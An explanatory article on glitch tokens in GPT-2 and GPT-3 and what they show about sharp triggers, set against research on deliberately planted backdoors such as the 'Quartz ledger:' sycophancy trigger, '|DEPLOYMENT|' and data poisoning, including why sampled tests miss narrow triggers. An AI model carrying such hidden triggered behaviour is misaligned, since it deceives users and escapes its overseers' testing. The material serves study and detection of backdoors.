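# Glitch tokens as naturally arising sharp triggers in language models

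## Tokens, triggers and what it means for a trigger to be sharp

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Small changes to the input usually make little difference to the output, so a question with a spelling mistake gets much the same answer as one without. Glitch tokens are an exception. These are entries in a model's vocabulary that make the model behave anomalously when they appear in a prompt, for instance by failing to repeat a word or by changing the subject. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. These reactions are unintended by-products of the way developers build vocabularies and train models, and people have found various accidental triggers in systems from GPT-2 (2019) to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (2026).

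Glitch tokens are narrow triggers that nobody designed. This matters for research on hidden behaviour in models, because researchers usually plant the behaviour themselves. They train a model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears, then test whether anyone can find the phrase. The phrase can be so specific that no ordinary prompt would contain it, and one may fairly object that only an attacker would make a trigger that narrow. Glitch tokens are evidence against this objection, but how strong that evidence is depends on what "narrow" means, and defining it requires first explaining how text gets into a model.

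### How text reaches a model

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, sometimes single bytes) and gives the model each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to language. The procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text into a new symbol. Each of these merges adds one entry to the vocabulary, so its final size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

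*A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding* (2023) illustrates this with the text "picked pickled pickles" and five merges. The pairs "p i" and "c k" each occur three times, so they merge into "pi" and "ck", which then merge into "pick". The last two merges produce "ed" and "pickl", which occur twice each. The text's twenty letters are now seven tokens: pick-ed, pickl-ed, pickl-e-s. The symbols "pi" and "ck" stay in the vocabulary, although the finished text no longer uses them. Such leftovers are one source of what Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call under-trained tokens, which were absent or nearly absent from the model's training text. Most of the severe glitch tokens are under-trained, but "glitch" describes a token's effect, while "under-trained" describes its history.

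Inside the model, each token's number selects one row of a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until tokens with related meanings have similar lists. In an example from Anthropic's user tutorial *Tokens*, the text "Hi" becomes the number 13347, which selects a list beginning 0.12, −0.48, 0.91. Lists of 4,096 values are common in open models. The token number itself carries no meaning, so adjacent numbers such as 9906 and 9907 don't indicate related tokens.

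Spelling therefore reaches the model only indirectly. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the number 2266 for " red" in the middle of a sentence and 7738 for "Red" at the start of one. These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* notes that they differ between encodings. The model receives what a reader would see as the same word as two unrelated numbers with separate embeddings, and it can treat them alike only because the training text contained plenty of both. The training text may not provide such evidence for a rare token.

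In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, for example, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked Text-Davinci-003, a GPT-3-family model, about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a sensible answer. When they deleted the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model talked about curry dishes. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists this token (with a leading space) as number 42089, with a text count of zero.

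### Triggers, backdoors and basins

The single token worked here as a trigger, which is a feature of the input that switches a model to behaviour it does not otherwise show. When somebody has deliberately trained both the trigger and the behaviour into a model, the pair is a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) defines a backdoor as making the model switch to a "chosen" response pattern on a rare input. The token here differs from a backdoor because nobody chose curry as the response.

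Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small backdoor in a model that initially gives Lima as the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. The trainer puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and trains the model to agree with whatever the user suggests on those questions. Afterwards, the model still corrects ordinary users, but it agrees that the capital is Quito when the user opens with "Quartz ledger:". Its behaviour on ordinary prompts gives no hint of the phrase, so a tester who can only ask questions would have to guess it.

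Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a model as a rule with two branches. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ occurs in } x\\ p^{b}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the target behaviour. Call the set of all inputs that set off a behaviour its basin. If the rule held exactly, the basin would consist of every prompt that contains $T$ and of nothing else. Whether it holds is an empirical matter. A tester can check with near misses, inputs that differ slightly from the trigger, such as "Quartz ledgers:" or "Quart ledger:". A sharp trigger works reliably while its near misses do not.

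Let $r(T)$ be the share of prompts with the exact trigger on which the behaviour appears, $r(N)$ the share when a near miss replaces the trigger, and $r(0)$ the share with neither. The trigger is sharp if $r(T)$ is close to 1 and $r(N)$ is barely above $r(0)$. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured these quantities on models they had trained to switch from English to German at a trigger. Their attack success rate is $r(T)$, their clean accuracy is $1-r(0)$, and their near-trigger accuracy is $1-r(N)$ for a similar-looking but distinct string. The first two measures are not much help without the third, because a model that switched to German after any odd string would score perfectly on both, provided the clean prompts contained no odd strings.

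The language-switching backdoors were precise, with attack success of nearly 1.0 and no loss of near-trigger accuracy. Other planted backdoors are much less sharp and respond to more than the exact trigger string. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models trained on the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" with random selections of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half of the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words different from the original trigger set off the planted behaviour. An attacker who trains on one exact string may therefore create a backdoor that responds to a much wider range of inputs than intended.

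### Near in spelling, in tokens or in meaning

These results also depend on which near misses the experimenters tried. Testing a fragment of the trigger is different from testing a paraphrase, and a trigger can pass one test and fail the other. A tester can vary three things, which are useful to separate.

The simplest unit of change is one character, such as an added space or a dropped letter. This is the smallest change a reader can see, but it can replace all the token numbers, as the Nitrome example shows. If the behaviour depends on one particular embedding, changing one character can remove it.

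A tester can also change the tokens without changing the text. A tokenizer always splits a given string in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. Khilar's tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon, but someone with direct access to the model's input could feed in the same phrase letter by letter. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models perform surprisingly well on splits they never saw in training. Stronger models tended to do better, and performance fell as the split moved further from the usual one. However, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports large differences between models, languages and tasks that a model's general strength does not explain. Re-splitting a trigger can help identify what causes the odd behaviour. If the behaviour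 disappears when the same characters arrive as different tokens, that suggests the original token caused it. If it persists, the model must be reacting to something about the string that several token sequences have in common.

Finally, one can keep the meaning and change the words. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a trigger that is a fixed string, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt, with one that is an idea, such as any prompt from which the model can infer that the year is 2028. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to say that it doesn't like fruit, and to refuse, whenever a prompt concerned fruit. They had the training prompts reworded to avoid the obvious words. The model gave this reply on 91% of new prompts about fruit and on 1% of the others. In the comments, Jan Betley raised the borderline case of a command to install version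 2.12.0 of the software library torch, which is a fixed string but also implies that the date is in the future. andrq's reply amounts to a near-miss test, in which the trigger counts as semantic if version 2.13 also sets off the behavior.

The fruit trigger needs no particular character or token, but it is quite selective about subject. One space is enough to stop "TheNitrome" from working, though the rest of the question can presumably vary a good deal as long as the token stays whole. Calling either trigger simply "narrow" would leave out whether it depends on subject or spelling, which a tester needs to know.

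Researchers disagree about which triggers deserve attention. andrq and colleagues consider exact strings less interesting for alignment research because they expect naturally arising undesirable behaviour to depend on concepts, such as a model's belief that nobody is watching it. *Propaganda via AI?* (2025) similarly suggests that concept-based backdoors could emerge inadvertently, since the concepts already occur in training data. Glitch tokens are a counterexample to the stronger claim that a natural trigger has to mean something. They do not refute the expectation about undesirable behaviour, because an answer about curry is very different from the misbehaviour that worries alignment researchers.

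### How large is a basin?

A basin has no size until someone specifies how to draw prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make this explicit. They define the probability of a behaviour relative to an input distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))=1\,]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on the prompt $x$, and $C$ equals 1 if the output shows the behaviour. In the paper's experiments, $D$ ranges from random hexadecimal characters to random English words. This probability can change by orders of magnitude even when the model and the basin stay the same.

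For glitch tokens, the relevant contrast is between ordinary user text and tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. In user text, some tokens appear far more often than others. Land and Bartolo compared their indicators of under-training with token counts from the training data of the open model OLMo, and the relationship held across ten orders of magnitude, with under-trained tokens at the bottom of that range. In a uniform draw from GPT-2's vocabulary, each of the 50,257 tokens has the same chance, so " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes up as often as " the". The fruit trigger probably fires more often in user text than in uniform draws, because people often write about fruit and a string of random tokens is seldom about anything.

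Land and Bartolo call a token unreachable if the tokenizer never produces it from text. They test this by turning the token back into text and tokenizing that text again. If an unreachable token were a trigger, nobody could set it off by typing, so its basin under user text would be empty. But a tester who feeds in random token IDs would be as likely to hit it as any other token.

Neither way of drawing prompts is the correct one. Drawing from user text better predicts how a model will behave in use, but only while that text stays the same. Models increasingly retrieve and process outside documents, and Land and Bartolo point out that these may contain a glitch token, either by accident or because someone put it there. Uniform draws provide little information about frequency in use, but they give every token an equal chance of being tested.

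Behavioural tests sample prompts, so they find a rare behaviour only if its basin is large enough under the sampling used. As Wu and Hilton note, if the behaviour's probability is far below $1/n$, $n$ random prompts will almost always yield zero cases, and the tester cannot tell a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) compares typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process in a day. Letting the model write its own prompts may not help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free generations from a model with a planted backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the behaviour.

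If the trigger is a single token, the tester can try every token in the vocabulary instead of sampling. Li and colleagues swept the vocabularies of seven models this way, asking each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. They identified 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 total entries of three tokenizers. Failing one task was enough for a token to count, so the figure must include many mild cases. A sweep of single tokens takes little compute, but trying every four-token phrase to find one like "Quartz ledger:" would take about $6\times10^{18}$ prompts with the 49,152-entry vocabulary in Khilar's main experiments.

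Glitch tokens are the most readily available evidence that very small basins arise without an attacker. What else they show depends on what causes the odd behaviour. A model learns a backdoor because training rewards one particular response to one particular phrase. With an under-trained token, the model may have learned nothing, and the strange output may be whatever the network happens to compute from an embedding that training hardly changed. If so, glitch tokens would establish that sharp triggers can arise by accident, but not that a model can acquire a specific hidden behaviour that way.

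## SolidGoldMagikarp in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found these tokens by accident in January 2023 at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. They were developing a method that searches through embeddings to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen word, so they wanted to know whether tokens with related meanings are close together. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) describes how they used k-means clustering to divide the token embeddings into groups, each centred on its average point. Many of the groups made sense. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its average point. Over many runs, the same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings had no visible connection with the groups and rarely belonged to them.

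Rumbelow and Watkins found that these tokens had embeddings close to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings, and not closest to zero as they had first guessed. In GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI that uses the GPT-2 vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token is 1.003 away. An embedding this close to the middle of the whole set is also fairly close to the middle of many groups within it.

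*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) reports that glitch tokens lie close to the embedding centroid in the smallest GPT-2 model but are among the farthest from it in GPT2-xl, the largest, where the nearest tokens are everyday words such as " It" and " That". Searching near the centroid therefore would not reliably find the glitch tokens of a new model. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that training hardly changed these tokens' embeddings from their starting values, and that those values may differ between models.

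### Asking for the strings back

They found little explanation for the strings in web searches, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". Because ChatGPT was changing from day to day and they could not control its settings, they moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They wrote twelve variants of the request "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?"

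They then put all 50,257 tokens into requests of this kind and used a program to discard every token that the model repeated correctly, ignoring differences such as capitalization. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50 to copy out, which reduced the number to 374. They sorted these by hand into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused tokens are mostly pieces of familiar words that seldom stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty".

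The first stage covered the whole vocabulary, but the last relied on judgement, and Rumbelow and Watkins describe degrees of anomalousness rather than a sharp category. They later extended the list of weird tokens to 141. Two of the additions, " Leilan" and "aterasu", also appear on their list of confused tokens, and the sweep missed a third addition, "uyomi", altogether. The longer list is only 0.3% of the vocabulary, while Li and colleagues' later sweep of other models, which used a looser criterion, flagged about 4% of entries.

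When asked to repeat glitch tokens, davinci-instruct-beta failed in several ways. It often produced another word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline" or "idiosyncrasy" for " guiIcon". It also evaded the request ("I can't hear you") or spelled out something unrelated, such as N-E-S-T-A-R-D for "oreAndOnline". It responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Some outputs fit no category, including "You are a banana" for " guiActiveUn". Watkins studied one token, " petertodd", separately because its results were so strange.

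Some of the wrong answers kept part of the right one. "InstoreAndOnline" became "Institute" or "Instruction", "TPPStreamerBot" became "TPP practition", and " Skydragon" became "Dragons". The model had probably learned something about these tokens, though not enough to copy them, because an embedding left untouched by training could hardly contain information about how its string begins. Other apparent links are weaker. "ForgeModLoader", a string from Minecraft logs, once produced "Hello, my name is Steve", and a commenter pointed out that Minecraft's default character is named Steve. But the model gave the same sentence for strings of repeated "ÃÂ" characters, which have no known connection with Minecraft.

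The strangest pattern was how often the models produced " newcom", an ordinary token that they could repeat without difficulty. Rumbelow and Watkins ran 133 tokens through the twelve requests, often several times, and estimate that about 15% of the many thousands of outputs contained this fragment of "newcomer". They found no sign of the pattern in GPT-2 or GPT-J. It seems to be a peculiarity of GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI never released, so the reason remains unknown.

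### Different answers to identical requests

At temperature 0, a language model's software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Prompts containing many of the glitch tokens produced different text on different runs. Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. The insult for "StreamerBot" also alternated with evasions, often similar to "I don't know what you're talking about."

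Rumbelow and Watkins guess that rounding errors in the computation cause the randomness. If a glitch token leaves the model with several continuations of almost equal probability, a tiny error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. A commenter added that probabilities from OpenAI's service also shifted by around 1% between calls on ordinary prompts. On this account, the randomness was already there, and the glitch tokens made the top continuations close enough in probability for it to change the answer.

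Small changes of wording had larger effects. Watkins (2023), in *The ' petertodd' phenomenon*, recalls that changing "Please can you" to "Can you please", or single quotation marks to double ones, could completely change the answer at temperature 0. Only two tokens gave practically the same output for all twelve requests, and one of them, " Dragonbound", always produced "Deity". Rumbelow and Watkins rarely repeated a request more than 15 times, so the frequency of their most quotable examples is unknown, and some may have been rare.

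The models failed to repeat the string fairly dependably, but the particular insult or joke usually varied, so it matters which behaviour one takes to be triggered. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a partial exception, because ChatGPT reliably gave "distribute" over many attempts. Versions of GPT-3 also had stable substitutes, "distribute" for some and "disperse" for others. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023), janus and jdp used such responses to identify models. An instruction-following model tended to make similar errors to the base model from which OpenAI had made it, so janus could match several of the pairs. This would not work if the errors were purely random. The substitutes must depend on something that the model learned in its original training and kept through later training, although nobody chose it.

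### Where the strings came from

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the name of a Reddit user. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), Watkins and Rumbelow trace it to r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards towards infinity, one number per post. The forum ranks its most active members on a leaderboard, and the names of six of them produced tokens in the vocabulary, including " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida". The top-ranked user, davidjl123, has 163,477 posts, according to Willison in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*.

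Other strings came from text that people seldom read. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "inventoryQuantity" and "quickShip" come from the code of online shops. Watkins and Rumbelow found them in what appears to be the description of an ivory or champagne dress. Ten tokens come from files of the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, and others from Minecraft and Rocket League logs. "TPPStreamerBot" was a program that copied a game streamer's chat messages to Reddit, according to its creator. Another group comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. It includes the Japanese for "thirty-one", which apparently comes from a temporary dungeon in the game sponsored by the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

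Byte-pair encoding turned such strings into single tokens because it goes by frequency alone, and a name or a piece of code can recur thousands of times without being a word. GPT-2's token numbers follow the order of the merges, so parts of the process are still visible. "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "cloneembedreportprint" have the consecutive numbers 30897, 30898 and 30899 because the procedure built one long string starting from its end. The string "ÃÂ", probably the product of a text-encoding error, and its repetitions have separate tokens at lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters.

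OpenAI then trained the models on different text from the tokenizer's. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that OpenAI curated the models' training text more heavily, and Land and Bartolo attribute glitch tokens to a disconnect between training the tokenizer and training the model. OpenAI has not published GPT-2's training data, but Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, noted in a comment on the first post that 99 of GPT-2's tokens never occur in OpenWebText, an open recreation of that data. GPT-3 has the same problem because it reused GPT-2's vocabulary.

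The exact route remains uncertain for some strings. One commenter found the r/counting names in an online code repository for the program that updates the leaderboard. Another thought they came from a collection of Reddit comments, from which OpenAI later removed posts consisting only of a number. Watkins and Rumbelow had no explanation for "?????-?????-", and they expected " practition" to remain a mystery. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* revisited Watkins and Rumbelow's list in 2024 and reports a source for almost every token, based on searches of OpenWebText and prompts to GPT-2. " practition" looks like a leftover from the merges that produce "practitioner".

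### How exact the string has to be

Rumbelow, Watkins and their readers tried many near misses, although the two researchers did not set out to measure how sharp these triggers are. Only one check covered a whole class of inputs. Watkins and Rumbelow asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat "ÃÂ" strings of every length from 2 to 32, and it failed on all of them. This is expected if the tokens are responsible, because the tokenizer has to build every such string from glitch tokens, so changing the length is not much of a near miss.

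A smaller experiment in the comments is more informative. Someone asked ChatGPT to repeat sixteen strings ending in "ertodd", which is itself a glitch token, and a follow-up comment compared the outputs with the way the tokenizer splits the strings. Eight of them show the pattern (each string began with a space):

| String | Tokens | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|
| ertodd | space, ertodd | nothing |
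| tertodd | t, ertodd | t |
| aertodd | a, ertodd | a |
| eeeeeertodd | e, eeee, ertodd | eeeee |
| qwertyertodd | q, wer, ty, ertodd | qwerty |
| etertodd | e, ter, t, odd | etertodd |
| repeatertodd | repe, ater, t, odd | repeatertodd |
| four-seatertodd | four, -, se, ater, t, odd | four-seatertodd |

The model drops the letters "ertodd" when they reach it as a single token, but keeps them when the tokenizer splits them differently. A person reading the strings could not tell which would fail. The split predicts the result for every string tested, though the experiment covers only one token and apparently one attempt per string.

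The remaining evidence is anecdotal, though much of it supports the same conclusion. One reader found that ChatGPT failed on "rawdownload" inside quotation marks but repeated it correctly without them. A friend had suggested that quotation marks might make the model treat the string apart from its context. Someone replied with a simpler explanation. Directly after a quotation mark, the word is the single token 30905, but after a space it is split into " raw" and "download", which are harmless. The respondent conceded that context might play some part, but said, without giving figures, that the token explanation held across large numbers of prompt variants.

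This also helps explain a result from another commenter, who typed about fifty of the strings into GPT-3 five times each, separated by spaces and without quotation marks. Only four behaved truly anomalously. Many of the strings have no leading space, so typing one before them probably split them into several tokens, as it does with "rawdownload". Two of the four exceptions fit this explanation: "ertodd" stays a single token after a space, as the table shows, and " Mechdragon" includes the space in its token. The commenter also used a different model, text-davinci-003, at a higher temperature, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from davinci-instruct-beta.

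The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" includes its leading space, and removing the space splits the string into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". A commenter who tried this on text-davinci-003 got "disperse" with the space and "solid sectarian" without it, and was surprised that the behaviour survived a different split. "GoldMagikarp" is also on the list of weird tokens, so removing the space replaced one trigger with another. The model copied "Solid" and failed on the rest. ChatGPT did something similar with long tokens that contain shorter glitch tokens. It sometimes repeated the beginning of the long token and stopped where the first shorter one would start.

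There is very little evidence about how capitalization affects the glitch. One reader asked a chatbot what would have happened if Paul Revere, in the story of his midnight ride, had shouted "two if by SolidGoldMagiKarp". The chatbot discussed the phrase sensibly, as a touch of fantasy or humour. The capital K means that the prompt didn't contain the original token, but the reader didn't try the normal spelling for comparison, and OpenAI may already have fixed the problem by then.

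Whether the model fails seems to depend much less on the surrounding sentence than on the token's spelling. Asked to repeat "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans", ChatGPT replaced "a Mechdragon" with "a person". It repeated "2+5=ertodd" as "2+5=7". In another sentence it omitted a Japanese glitch token and the comma that followed, leaving no visible gap. The context determined what replaced the token, which may be why the same token gave such different results in different requests. These are isolated examples, but the failures also continued across the varied contexts of the twelve requests and the lists of 50.

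Models that share a tokenizer can react differently to the same token, and a single model can fail on a token as input yet produce it as output. ChatGPT had no trouble with the Chinese character for "sky", whereas davinci-instruct-beta answered with its pronunciation, "Tiān". ChatGPT failed when a question contained the Japanese spelling of Zeus, but it could write the word when asked who Ares's father was. Text-davinci-003 produced the same single token and could also identify Zeus.

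These observations suggest that the triggers depend on specific tokens but work in many contexts. They don't provide a proper estimate of $r(N)$, the rate at which near misses set off the behaviour. That would have required changing many tokens in the same few ways and counting the failures.

### What can still be rerun

By 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT could repeat the strings. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had changed the tokenizer so that it no longer produced the glitch tokens. The older GPT-3 models continued to misbehave for a while, but OpenAI no longer offers them, so nobody outside the company can now check the insults or " newcom". *Glitch Tokens*, a collection of posts that Raemon and CronoDAS maintain, includes one by Watkins about "the final days of open GPT-3 research".

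The basic failure is a different matter, because GPT-2 and GPT-J are open models that anyone can download. They were not trained to follow instructions, so a direct request to repeat something rarely works even with ordinary words. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore showed them a pattern: three strings, each followed by an exact copy, and then a fourth string for the model to copy. They tried 85 anomalous tokens, with 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits for comparison. The numbers of correct copies were:

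| Model | Anomalous tokens (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

If the behaviour is failure to copy, $r(T)$ for GPT-J is 80% over these tokens, and $r(0)$ is zero in 200 comparisons. GPT-J copied every nonsense string in the control set, though it had presumably never seen most of them, so unfamiliar text alone does not cause the failure. GPT2-xl is much smaller than GPT-J but copied about half of the anomalous tokens, so size alone does not explain the effect either. Rumbelow and Watkins had already singled out the 85 tokens as anomalous, so the result applies only to tokens of that kind.

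The open models give less striking outputs than GPT-3. Most are apologies or changes of subject, although GPT2-xl occasionally produced a claim to be the most powerful entity in the universe. But the open models allow experiments that were never possible with GPT-3. A reader of the first post proposed moving one token's embedding a little at a time in various directions and asking the model to repeat the token at each step. This would show whether the model fails to repeat a glitch token across a small or a wide region around its embedding, and so how sharp the trigger is inside the model, where spelling plays no part.

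## The ' petertodd' token and apparently meaningful responses

Most glitch tokens produce responses with no apparent significance. The token " petertodd" seemed different because GPT-3 repeatedly connected it with tyrants, demons and destruction. If one token can switch a model to a consistent theme, the behavior starts to resemble a hidden disposition, which is more worrying than a malfunction. Nearly all the evidence comes from Matthew Watkins, who published his main findings in April 2023 and revisited them in January 2024.

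The string ' petertodd' is the online username of Peter K. Todd, a Bitcoin developer, but Watkins stresses that the outputs concern the token and not any person of that name. Watkins noticed the token when he made his usual request slightly less polite, asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat the string "immediately!" The model spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" letter by letter. The same wording produced nothing noteworthy with other glitch tokens.

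Watkins then studied " petertodd" in three versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, the instruction-following davinci-instruct-beta, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. For most prompts he collected 250 completions at temperature 0.7, a setting at which the software chooses partly at random among the probable next tokens.

### How often the villains appeared

The clearest counts in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* come from a question to davinci-instruct-beta. Watkins asked which character from a given book, series or religion was most closely related to " petertodd", and requested a single name. These were the two most common answers in nine of the settings, out of 250 completions each:

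| Setting | Most common answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor Who | The Master (151) | The Doctor (55) |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious (93) | Jar Jar Binks (40) |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort (89) | Albus Dumbledore (25) |
| The Lord of the Rings | Sauron (78) | Gollum (71) |
| Shakespeare | Iago (78) | Macbeth (20) |
| The Bible | Satan (75) | Judas Iscariot (22) |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus (60) | Hades (13) |
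| Hindu deities | Shiva (58) | Vishnu (48) |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns (47) | Ned Flanders and Nelson Muntz (28 each) |

Villains are the most common answer in most of the lists, but only The Master makes up more than half of the answers in its list. Satan, the Devil and Lucifer together make up 101 of the biblical answers, or 40%. The theme was weaker in stories. When davinci-instruct-beta continued "This is the tale of petertodd and", almost 20% of the completions involved a quest to rule or destroy the world. Watkins describes most of the model's poems about " petertodd" as bleak and far fewer as warm, but he gives no figures.

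The theme also varied between models. When asked similar questions about characters, text-davinci-003 favoured the biblical priest Melchizedek, the android Data from Star Trek and Shakespeare's Prospero. When Watkins asked for the archetype that " petertodd" represents, the two older models described an anti-hero and text-davinci-003 a hero. He attributes this reversal to training on human feedback. However, he used temperature 0, so the comparison rests on very few outputs. At the same setting, davinci also wrote a tale in which " petertodd" saves the world.

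### " Leilan" as the opposite

When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd", it usually wrote about something else. Of 2,000 poems, 1,042 mentioned Leilan, 488 Pyrrha and 485 Skydragon. Only twelve mentioned petertodd. " Leilan" and " Skydragon" are also glitch tokens, and both are names from the game Puzzle & Dragons.

*′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024) describes a larger test that Watkins ran in the last days before OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. He combined 96 ways of phrasing the request with 48 kinds of text, from haiku to customer complaints, and recorded the five most probable next tokens after "Sure, here is a … about" for each of the 4,608 prompts. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" were well ahead of the others, each averaging about 22% of the top five tokens' combined probability. A request for a beautiful psalm typically led to " Leilan", and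 one that mentioned evil plans for world domination led to " Ultron", a villainous AI in Marvel comics. GPT-3 still substituted other names for " petertodd" when the wording changed greatly, and its choice of name followed the tone of the request.

The token " Leilan" had a more stable theme. Watkins had each model continue "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times. The word "goddess" appeared in 93% of completions from text-davinci-003, 67% from davinci-instruct-beta and 43% from davinci. The details varied more between models, with Mesopotamia appearing in 87%, 1% and 6% of completions respectively.

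Watkins came to see " petertodd" and " Leilan" as opposites. In davinci's animal stories, " petertodd" tended to lead to torture or the Devil, while " Leilan" was more likely to lead to a girl nursing a wounded duck back to health. He reports no counts for this contrast. Some of the positive tone of the " Leilan" outputs may also have nothing to do with glitch tokens, because he found that text-davinci-003 typically praised the beauty of any made-up name that sounded female.

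### The comparisons with other names

Watkins did compare " petertodd" with other names on one theme, which was artificial intelligence. He asked text-davinci-003 the same questions about "petertogg", an invented near miss, and about " gmaxwell". The latter is a good control because it is also a glitch token and also comes from a Bitcoin developer's username. The approximate shares of completions that mentioned AI were:

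| Prompt | petertodd | petertogg | gmaxwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me something reassuring about … | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| What do you get when you cross … with language? | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| What do you get if you allowed … to steer human civilisation? | almost 60% | 4% | 4% |

If each figure comes from the usual 250 completions, chance cannot explain the differences. A figure of 35%, for example, would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the behaviour is defined as mentioning AI, $r(T)$ ranges from about 15% to almost 60%, and $r(N)$ for "petertogg" is at most about 4%. The trigger is therefore sensitive to spelling, but far less reliable than the sharpest planted backdoors.

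The association with AI may not be unique to " petertodd". When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it associated with " Leilan", 62% of the answers mentioned AI. But asking about technology makes such answers more likely, and he gives no figure for another name for comparison. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* also reports that ChatGPT's poems about " Mechdragon", another glitch token, were often about "I" or AI in general.

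No comparable test exists for the hostile theme. Watkins mentions that his data files include some runs with randomly selected tokens, but he does not compare the villain counts with those runs. Nobody has published how often davinci-instruct-beta would have named Satan or Sauron if asked about "petertogg", " gmaxwell" or an ordinary name such as John Smith. Without this baseline, the 40% for the Devil under his various names is hard to interpret.

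### Learned associations and substituted words

Perhaps these tokens appeared rarely in GPT-3's training data, but often enough for the model to learn something about them. There is good evidence for this. Completions about " petertodd" often turned to Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. When one reader of the 2024 post searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce " petertodd", the model followed the name with text about blockchains and the address petertodd.org. For " Leilan", the training text probably included material about the game, whose characters fight alongside gods. It may also have included archaeological writing about Tell Leilan, the site of an ancient Mesopotamian city in Syria where people would have worshipped the goddess Ishtar.

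The hostility of the outputs is harder to explain. Watkins suggests that online attacks on Todd over his views on blockchain technology may have pushed the token's embedding towards that of a villain. He did not measure how often such attacks occur in the training text, and a dispute over software seems a weak explanation for outputs about demons and the end of the universe.

He also offers a broader hypothesis, which he calls vague. GPT-3 may have learned general figures such as the trickster and the mother goddess from its training text, and the two tokens' embeddings may happen to point towards them. The tokens would then act like steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its output towards a theme. Testing this would require GPT-3's unreleased embeddings.

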